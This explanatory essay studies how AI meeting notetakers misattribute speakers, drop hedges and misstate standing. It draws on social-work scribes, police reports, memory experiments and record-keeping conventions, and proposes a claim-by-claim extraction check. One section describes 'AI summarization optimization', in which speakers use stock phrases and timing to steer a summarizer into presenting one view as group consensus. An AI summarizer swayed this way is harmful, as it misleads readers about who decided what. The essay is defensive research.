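Nobody had found the weapons by July 2004, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The missing caveats explain only part of the failure, because the committee found that the classified estimate's main judgments also overstated the evidence or lacked support in it (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). A faithful white paper would therefore still have been wrong about Iraq, but the public would have known that the Air Force disagreed about the drones. The comparison can't show whether that would have changed anyone's vote.

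The committee could trace the changes because it had both texts. If an organization deletes its recording and keeps only the AI summary, no one can make that comparison later.

### Care records, police reports and council minutes

The best-documented cases of AI use in official records come from British social work. Social workers use AI tools to transcribe visits and meetings and to draft notes for a person's file. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, found 85 local authorities using such tools in social care, according to CARE (2026), a Christian charity. CARE also mentions reports of official records that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Such an error could affect decisions about someone's care long after the visit, and the person may never see the note.

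The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities, along with senior staff who buy or evaluate the tools, according to DIGIT. Many social workers welcomed the time the tools saved. But the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Interviews can't establish how often the tools make errors, and the interviewees had all used the tools, so their views may not represent those of social workers who avoid them.

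The review rules rely heavily on the individual. According to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), social workers are fully accountable for what the tools write, yet they lack training and guidance, safeguards are inconsistent, and there is no consensus on when to use the tools. Holding one person responsible makes clear who is to blame for a false statement but doesn't make the statement easier to spot. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes for the institute that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences.

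In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues describe a two-week trial in South Korea in which they gave an AI scribe to four social workers who care for older people at home. They point out that care records help determine who is eligible for welfare. If a client says, "I can manage the stairs on a good day," and the record leaves out "on a good day," she might lose some help. But the scribe also picked up information that the social workers had missed in their interviews, so a record written without AI isn't necessarily safer for the client.

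Police officers in several US states file reports that software drafted from body-camera audio, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). These recordings seem especially likely to cause misattribution, because an officer, a suspect and bystanders may all be shouting into one microphone. If the report attributes a bystander's "he had a knife" to the officer, it presents hearsay as the testimony of a trained witness. A draft made only from audio also can't include silent actions, such as a nod or a raised hand, unless someone described them aloud.

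The closest evidence for legislatures and councils comes from experiments, not from minutes that an official body has adopted. For example, the models that left out many mid-debate speakers in the European Parliament were summarizing old debates for researchers. In official minutes, such an omission could leave voters unable to tell whether their representative had objected to a law.

### AI notes in court

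Lawyers worry that AI notes preserve too much. In a lawsuit, each side may have to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* explains that an AI notetaker records jokes, inaccurate statements and offhand comments, all of which could end up in discovery. If a director jokes, "Let's hope the regulator never tries this one," the written remark looks like an admission.

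This complaint and the evidence that summaries leave things out can both be true, because a notetaker often produces both a transcript and a summary. The summary may omit the speaker's doubts even though the joke is still in the transcript. If the board also approves its own minutes, a court could have three accounts of one meeting that differ on who said what.

The lawyers' advice also serves a particular client, the board. One of the lawyers, Doug Raymond, said that minutes should be accurate but also "have the emphasis that the board would like". A shareholder who thinks the directors hid a fault might want offhand remarks kept, since one could be the best evidence that the directors knew about it. So minutes written by people are biased too, and a full transcript may help people outside the room more than polished minutes would.

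Another concern is privilege, the rule that keeps conversations between lawyers and their clients confidential. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a New York ruling from February 2026. The judge ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had shared them with a third party, Anthropic's chatbot Claude. If an AI notetaker's supplier also counts as a third party, a board might lose privilege over legal advice it discusses while the notetaker is running.

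Other courts have been more protective. According to ABA Journal, a federal judge in Detroit ruled that a woman representing herself didn't have to hand over her ChatGPT transcripts. In March, a Colorado judge protected another self-represented person's exchanges with AI as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. All three rulings concern people's own use of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat meeting notes. The New York City Bar Association had already advised lawyers in 2025 to consider whether it is wise to record, transcribe or summarize with AI, and to tell clients about the drawbacks.

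The usual safeguard for minutes is approval. A board or council typically receives a draft before its next meeting, and members ask for corrections and then vote to accept it. This gives the auditor a chance to point out that her objection is missing, and it separates the board's official account from a summary that nobody has checked. But a majority can vote to accept minutes that a dissenter disputes. Approval also depends on members' memories of the meeting unless someone checks the recording.

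### Would participants notice the mistake?

People who attended a meeting may be less able to correct its summary if reading it changes what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether an inaccurate summary can have this effect, using short video clips rather than meetings. In each 25-second animation, a red car approached a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other.

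The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five from each model for each clip. SmarterArticles reports that 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that weren't in the clip. These figures come from two models, two clips and one prompt. They aren't an error rate for meeting summaries, which start from words instead of moving images.

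The memory experiment had two sessions:

1. Participants watched one of the clips.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that was either accurate or named the wrong sign. They then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers.

After checks for inattention, 328 people remained. Among them, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants did much better when asked whether the scene took place by day or night (96.6% correct), so they hadn't forgotten the whole clip.

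According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), it made no difference whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the summary, how much they trusted AI, or how familiar they were with it. The effect is also older than chatbots. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian, then read the officer's error-filled report. Their later answers often matched the report. AI may simply spread the problem by producing written accounts of many meetings that would previously have had none.

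The experiment can't fully distinguish changed memories from forgotten ones. Some participants may have forgotten the sign and accepted the summary's version. In either case, a person approving minutes would not ask for a correction.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to meetings. The researchers created the wrong-sign summaries by editing AI text, so the experiment tested a planted substitution. The models' most striking fault was omission, and the experiment doesn't show that people forget an objection because the minutes leave it out. Participants had also only watched the event, whereas someone who objected at a meeting probably remembers doing so. Several people usually read draft minutes, and any one of them could catch a mistake. On the other hand, the effect could be stronger for meetings, because real minutes may arrive weeks later and a word like "might"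 is probably harder to remember than a road sign.

The timing of approval could make it less reliable. SmarterArticles recounts experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a similar accident. Misleading information impaired their memory more when they received it just before the test than immediately after the slides. Members often read draft minutes shortly before they vote on them, so they may see an error when it can most affect their memory of the meeting.

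Even people who remember correctly may not speak up. In Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which people read a text and then received misleading AI summaries or chats about it. They retained less of the true information and were less confident in what they did recall. A director who remembers correctly but is unsure might well defer to a clearly written draft.

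Members who missed the meeting are even less able to catch errors. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an AI assistant began giving wrong answers about videos without warning. People who hadn't watched the relevant part then got only about 20% of their answers right, and having the assistant made almost no difference to their confidence. An absent director's vote to approve the minutes therefore adds little protection against errors.

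A warning that AI wrote the draft may not help much. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of people who read AI summaries alongside user reviews, most participants were already sceptical and said they preferred the reviews. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as more influential. They seem to have underestimated its effect on them, which a label wouldn't fix.

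Checking an AI-generated report for errors does help. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report, with or without errors. The errors impaired their memory and changed their view of the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards, actively checking the report for errors and watching body-camera footage, largely reduced these effects. The same team's conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the safeguards more modestly as "partial protection".

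The participants had read about the incident instead of seeing it, so they were more like supervisors than witnesses. Still, the results suggest that a board should do more than ask whether everyone is happy with the minutes. It could ask each member to check their own remarks for mistakes and make the recording available to anyone who isn't sure.

### Speaking to suit the notetaker

If a summary becomes the record, people have a reason to influence it. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call such attempts AI summarization optimization, by analogy with how websites try to rank higher in search results. They expect speakers to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings in many summaries. Speakers might also keep their statements short, repeat them, and make them early or when the topic changes.

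One of their examples is "Our takeaway here is in alignment moving forward." If a summary turns that into "The team agreed," one person's remark gains the standing of a group decision, and anyone who stayed silent appears to have supported it.

So far, this is an argument and a prediction. Evron and Schneier don't measure how often speakers do it or how much it changes a summary. They say research confirms the weakness, but the research they describe is about how models treat a text's position and phrasing, not how people behave in meetings. Judging by the parliamentary debates, speaking early would work better with some models than others. Researchers could test the effect of phrasing directly by summarizing two versions of a transcript that differ only in one speaker's stock phrases, then comparing how much of that speaker's view each summary includes.

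It is sometimes legitimate to speak for the record, as when a councillor tells the note-taker, "Please record that I voted against this." The auditor could reasonably do the same, since a clear objection is harder to overlook than a hesitant one. It becomes a problem when a speaker presents a personal view as the group's conclusion. Evron and Schneier describe a defence in which summarizers give less weight to phrases that do this, but such a summarizer might also play down a junior employee's "the key point is that this is unsafe".

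Some people say less when a notetaker is running. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, told the Associated Press that he won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. The story also suggests turning it off only for delicate topics. That may be sensible for protecting legal advice, but a board that did this for every awkward subject would leave auditors without a detailed record of its most difficult decisions.

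## How can a summary be made that keeps names, hedges and standing?

Central banks, parliaments and intelligence agencies were carefully recording who thought what long before AI notetakers existed. Their conventions differ because each could do without different details. Developers can borrow from all of them.

### Federal Reserve minutes

Nineteen officials take part in the meetings that set US interest rates, and 12 of them vote. The minutes come out three weeks later and mostly replace names with words for how many officials held a view. Meade, Burk and Josselyn (2015), in *The FOMC meeting minutes*, reproduce a list of these words from largest to smallest: all, all but one, almost all, most, many, several, few, a couple and one. The minutes also separate "members", who vote, from "participants", who include the officials without a vote, so readers can tell from a single word whether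 a view came from people with the power to decide.

ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026), an Associated Press story about the October meeting, shows what this leaves out. "Some" officials had wanted to raise rates immediately, but the story can name only the two who formally dissented, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack. One unnamed official seemed to agree with Governor Christopher Waller that a half-point rise in December was worth considering, but it wasn't clear whether the official had a vote. A "vast majority" worried about lasting inflation. That phrase isn't on the older list, so readers have to guess how it compares with "most".

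The names become public after five years, when the Fed publishes full transcripts. It also issues a short statement right after each meeting. In 2006 Ben Bernanke, then chairman, described the statement as closer to a consensus and the minutes as an attempt to cover the range of views. An AI summary usually has to convey both the consensus and the range of views in a few paragraphs, and a separate section for disagreements might help.

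Words that count speakers, such as "one participant", suit a committee whose members have similar jobs and answer the same question. On the invented panel, "one participant said that developers must file incident reports" would be nearly worthless, because the announcement only matters if it comes from the regulator. Counts can also mislead when compared over time. Meade and colleagues found that the share of statements about participants' views that reported near-unanimity fell from almost 60% in 2005 to about 25% in 2014. The officials may have disagreed more, or the minutes may have reported their disagreements more fully.

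### Hansard

Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, keeps every speaker's name and most of their words. UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* describes it as "substantially verbatim", without repetitions and obvious mistakes. The standard definition, from the procedural guide Erskine May, adds that the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" (quoted in Feldman, 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). Hansard reporters often cut "I think" when it is only a habit, but try to keep it when the speaker means it. A summarizer has to make the same judgment, usually without hearing the speaker.

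A record this full is long, and it still has gaps. Researchers who compared reports of Prime Minister's Questions with the audio found that Hansard leaves out shouts of agreement or dismay, which can subtly change the meaning of what someone said, according to Coventry University's *More modern method needed to record parliamentary debate, research suggests*. The Speaker can also order remarks removed, and Feldman quotes a 2008 ruling that did so.

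Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* calls for a more strictly verbatim approach to politically sensitive subjects, and for keeping committee witnesses' exact words even when the wording is confusing. An AI summary could likewise paraphrase routine remarks and quote commitments, accusations and objections. Speakers in the Scottish Parliament can suggest corrections to the Official Report, but they may not change the sense of what they said if the report has it right. That rule would suit draft summaries too, because a panelist who regrets a remark has a reason to say it was misreported.

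### Probability words in intelligence reports

After the failures over Iraq, Congress required US intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood, both tied to the same percentages.

| Term | Alternative | Probability (%) |
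|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 |

The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Analysts with good sources can have high confidence that the chance of an attack is low, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the confidence with the probability. The directive also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments, and to describe what affects a source's credibility, such as access, motives and expertise.

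The scale replaces the speaker's own wording, which is fine for analysts who have agreed to it but wrong for a panel. If the engineer's "might" became "unlikely" or "20–45%", the summary would attribute to her a forecast she never made. A moderator could ask panelists for percentages, but a summarizer shouldn't add them afterwards. The rules on sources suit panels better. With "The moderator had heard from labs that she did not name", readers can decide how much weight to give the rumour, and the summary doesn't judge whether it is true.

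### When should a summary leave names out?

Sometimes the speakers have agreed that nobody will name them. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of the speaker or of anyone else present. The policy institute Chatham House says the aim is to encourage open discussion.

To follow the Chatham House Rule, an AI summary has to do more than delete names. "A regulator said" reveals an affiliation, and a list of attendees breaks the Rule even if it attributes no statements to them. The working notes matter too. According to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a page on how the research institute runs such events, RFF's notes omit speakers' identities and affiliations whether a person or an AI takes them.

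The summary can still keep the hedges: "One participant said early results suggest that a safety test misses about a third of failures." Official standing is harder to keep, because the writer can't report a regulator's decision as official without revealing that a regulator was there. The writer would have to wait for the regulator to publish it.

### A record for every claim

A language model that writes a summary in one go has to find, choose and word the claims at the same time. The procedure below separates these steps.

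1. **Extract.** A model goes through the transcript and fills in a record for each claim, with the speaker, the exact words, any hedge, the standing and the number of the turn.
2. **Check.** Software and a second model compare each record with the transcript.
3. **Select.** The system chooses which records to use, with at least one from every speaker who made a substantive point.
4. **Write.** A model turns the chosen records into prose and links each sentence to its turn. The system then compares the prose with the records.

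Ordinary code can do much of the checking. It can search the turn for the exact words, compare the speaker's name with the turn's label, and confirm that the hedge occurs in the quotation. Checking a speaker's standing takes judgment and may depend on a different part of the transcript. If the engineer gave her disclaimer in turn 2 and her guess in turn 31, the record needs both turn numbers. When a speaker passes on someone else's claim, the record also needs a field for the original source, so that "the regulator told me the test was fine" is recorded as the moderator's account of what the regulator said.

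For the parts that need judgment, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has a checklist of 11 questions for evaluating summaries of conversations. One is whether the summary credits each statement to the participant who made or owns it. Another is whether it treats hypotheticals, jokes and reported remarks as such, rather than as the speaker's own position. A revision to the checklist rules out presenting one side of a speaker's mixed view as the whole view.

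### The invented panel, claim by claim

These are the records for the original four-person panel, with one turn each.

| Turn | Speaker | Exact words | Hedge | Standing | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator | "We have decided that developers must file incident reports from March." | None | Official decision | None |
| 2 | Engineer | "Speaking only for myself, I'd guess we might ship in spring." | "I'd guess", "might" | Personal guess | None |
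| 3 | Researcher | "Our early results suggest the test misses about a third of failures." | "Early results suggest", "about" | Preliminary finding by her team | How many failures the team tested |
| 4 | Moderator | "I've heard other labs see the same." | "I've heard" | Hearsay | Which labs, and what "the same" covers |

Filling in the last column exposes an ambiguity that is easy to miss in the transcript. The other labs might also find that the test misses a third of failures, or only that it misses some. The final text can say so:

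> The regulator announced that developers must file incident reports from March (turn 1). An engineer, speaking for herself, guessed that her company's product might ship in spring (turn 2). A researcher said early results suggest that the test misses about a third of failures (turn 3). The moderator had heard that other labs see the same (turn 4). It is not clear from the transcript which labs the moderator meant, or whether their figure is also about a third.

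The main paragraph is the same fifty-word summary given at the beginning, so the procedure hasn't improved the prose, but it gives a way to catch faults. If the summary swaps the researcher and the moderator, their names no longer match turns 3 and 4. If it leaves out the moderator, record 4 has no matching sentence. If it drops "early results suggest", a recorded hedge is missing from the prose. The phrase "announced on her company's behalf" would contradict the standing in record 2.

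### How well does extraction work?

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. The closest match is FRAME, a system that *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests on two collections of meetings. FRAME extracts facts, each with one claim and the context needed to understand it. An LLM judge checks them against the transcript, and about 5% need repair. The system then labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or context, scores its relevance from 1 to 10 and keeps about 40% of them. It arranges these in an outline and turns that into the summary without adding anything new.

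Using GPT-4o on real meeting talk, FRAME reduced the severity of both hallucinations and omissions by two points on a five-point scale, which is a large improvement. But an automatic judge gave the scores, apparently using the same model that wrote the summaries, and the scores don't separate wrong names from other errors.

FRAME would also need changes to work well for panels. Its extraction instructions filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", along with fillers like "Mm-hmm". That may suit a business meeting where people want the decisions, but it could delete the engineer's guess before the later steps. The records have no separate field for the speaker. Decisions get the highest relevance scores and background the lowest, so the moderator's rumour would probably not be selected.

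The wording of extraction instructions affects whether names and hedges are kept. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) includes a prompt for splitting minutes into single facts. Under this prompt, the model must omit nothing and write "Mark" instead of "he", which protects attribution. But each fact must also be "one concise, objective declarative sentence", which may encourage the model to drop hedges. A separate field for the hedge makes the omission visible, even if the model still writes the claim too firmly.

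Summarizing in small pieces has better support as a way to avoid leaving out speakers, since hierarchical summarization made coverage of European Parliament debates more even. Specific instructions have helped preserve hedges, though mostly in texts by single authors. The field for official standing has the least support. Authority labels worked well in agents' notes, but those experiments used artificial conversations with an assistant, where nobody switched between a personal and an official role.

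### A second model as editor

A developer can have one model write the summary and another correct it, instead of building records. In *What's Wrong?*, the 2024 study of 200 meeting summaries, Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4 look for nine kinds of error and then rewrite the faulty summaries. GPT-4 was much better at finding errors when a separate run looked for each kind than when one run looked for all nine. The figures below are for the version that explained its reasoning. The last column shows what a program would score by giving every summary the more common answer, "error" or "no error".

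| Error | One run for all errors (% correct) | One run per error (% correct) | Same answer every time (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing references, including wrong speakers | 63.0 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Hallucination | 59.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Missing topics | 81.5 | 90.0 | 81.0 |

The average across all nine was about 89%. The 91.5% for references is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored 81%. Still, a single run for all errors did worse than that program, so the separate runs clearly helped.

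When the editing model received explanations of the errors, its repairs improved the summaries' average rank from 6.75 to 3.75 (1 is best), slightly better than the 4.04 for human-written summaries. GPT-4 also did the ranking, though people checked a sample. The other scores covered relevance, informativeness, conciseness and coherence, so the results don't show how many wrong names the editor fixed or whether it introduced new ones.

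Adding the full transcript to the explanations gave a worse average rank, 4.74, although the summaries scored higher for informativeness. The transcript made the prompt five times as long, and the researchers suspect that repetition and unnecessary detail confused the model. But an editor that can't see the transcript has to rely on the explanation, which may be wrong. Claim records could be a compromise, because the editor would need only the records behind a disputed sentence, and perhaps a few surrounding turns of the transcript, to fix it.

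FRAME has a newer version of this step, in which a reviewing model counts the errors in a draft and returns it for revision if there are too many. There are separate limits for accuracy, coverage, formatting and adherence to the outline. One revision was enough in the experiments. The limit for factual accuracy is three errors, so a draft with one wrong name could pass, and the limit should be zero for errors in attribution and standing.

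### Links and blanks

Linking each sentence to the recording or transcript makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. The Microsoft recap system in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* offered a version of this, letting users open a chapter of the meeting, read shorter summaries within it and reach the raw transcript underneath. The seven users found this view helpful for understanding discussions, but the trial was too small to show whether links reduce misattribution.

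A reader who follows a link and finds the figure may still overlook the hedge beside it. Showing the quotation next to the summary sentence, with the hedge highlighted, would probably work better than a turn number. The display should also include any disclaimer about the speaker's standing, even if it came much earlier.

Instructions also need to let models leave a field blank. When Porada and colleagues asked models to list the tasks from a meeting, they told them to write "Unassigned" if nobody had named an owner. That removes one reason to guess, but it can't stop a model from confidently naming the wrong person, as often happened in those tests. No study covered here measures how often models leave a field blank when they should. A summary that attributed everything to "an unidentified speaker" would avoid misattribution but be of little use.

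### What does it cost?

The turn references and the note on what isn't clear lengthen the panel's summary from 50 words to 77. The four speakers used only 41 words, so this summary is longer than its source. A summary of an hour-long panel could cut far more, but each sentence would still need a speaker, a hedge where there was one, and a link. A writer can save words by grouping one person's claims under a single "she said", provided they all have the same standing.

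Prose written from records can also be stilted, because repeating "said" soon becomes tiresome and many livelier verbs change the meaning. In minutes, a little monotony seems acceptable. A newsletter might instead use the records to check a livelier draft.

Checking also takes computing power. In the 2024 study, checking for six of the nine kinds of error required the transcript, which averaged about 16,000 tokens. Running those checks separately means reading about 96,000 tokens of transcript, compared with 16,000 for a plain summary. That may be worthwhile for a board meeting but wasteful for a daily chat between colleagues. Using the same extracted records for several summaries can offset some of the extra computing. A journalist might want the objections and a customer the dates, and both summaries could use the same records.

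A more serious weakness is that early mistakes are hard to undo. If the extraction misses the auditor's objection, the writer can't restore it, because the rule against inventions restricts the writer to the records. Someone or something has to check the records against the whole transcript for gaps. Wrong speaker labels are harder to catch, because the records will match the transcript. Only the recording, or a person who was there, can show that both are wrong.

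### Who checks the draft?

Human review can catch what the software misses, but people's summaries aren't a perfect standard. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written reference summaries of meetings scored 80.8 for faithfulness and 15.1 for completeness. Completeness was low partly because such summaries tend to be short. The faithfulness score is harder to excuse, though the people who verified the facts agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect).

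The researchers helped those annotators by highlighting the quarter of the source sentences most similar to each fact. A review tool could save time by doing the same, as long as it also showed any disclaimers.

Listening to the recording also helps. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) reports that people produced high-quality summaries of conversations when they repeatedly edited one another's drafts with access to the audio. That is too much work for most meetings, but a reviewer could listen to only the passages where the hedge or standing is in doubt.

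Reviewers who keep getting false alarms will start to dismiss warnings without checking them, including the correct ones. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 wrongly reported an error about 12% to 15% of the time. If nine independent checks each raise a false alarm 14% of the time, a faultless summary has about a 74% chance (1 − 0.86⁹) of getting at least one.

It may be better to have each speaker check only the records of their own remarks, with the quotations beside them, to see whether the name, hedge and standing are right. The engineer would have one line to read, and she is the person best placed to notice that her guess has been recorded as a company plan. Scotland's rule would stop her from replacing it with a different guess. An editor would still have to look for missing remarks and ask the moderator which labs she meant.
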